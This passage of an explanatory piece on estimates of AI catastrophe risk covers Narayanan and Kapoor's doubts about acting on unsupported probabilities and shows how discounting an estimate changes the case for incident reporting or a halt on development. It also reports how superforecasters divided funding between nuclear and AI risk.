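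Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of arithmetic because, when billions of lives are at stake, even a 1 percent risk seems to justify drastic measures. They think a number that nobody can support should not have so much influence. Officials also disagree about which numbers are alarming. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist with an estimate of 15 percent, which is above the experts' median. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have governments adopt policies that suit a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restricting AI development because they think it would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that if forecasts are as unreliable as they say, they can hardly be confident that restrictions would increase the risk, and that a good policy should also work if the risk is high.

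How much the discount matters depends on the measure. Requiring companies to report serious incidents is a small burden and might be justified even if the chance of catastrophe were only 1 percent, so it would pass at either 12 percent or 3. A long halt to the development of advanced AI would give up large benefits and might be justified only above 5 percent, so lowering the estimate from 12 percent to 3 would reverse the decision. A fourfold discount changes the answer only for measures whose threshold lies between 3 and 12 percent, and better evidence for the factor of four would help in deciding on those.

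The forecasters in the 2022 tournament had to make a similar choice. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4 percent and of an AI catastrophe at 2.13 percent. After the tournament, they were asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on such dangers, and they gave nuclear risk the most. But when Hadshar and the institute looked at how superforecasters and experts would spend an extra $10,000 or assign 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share.
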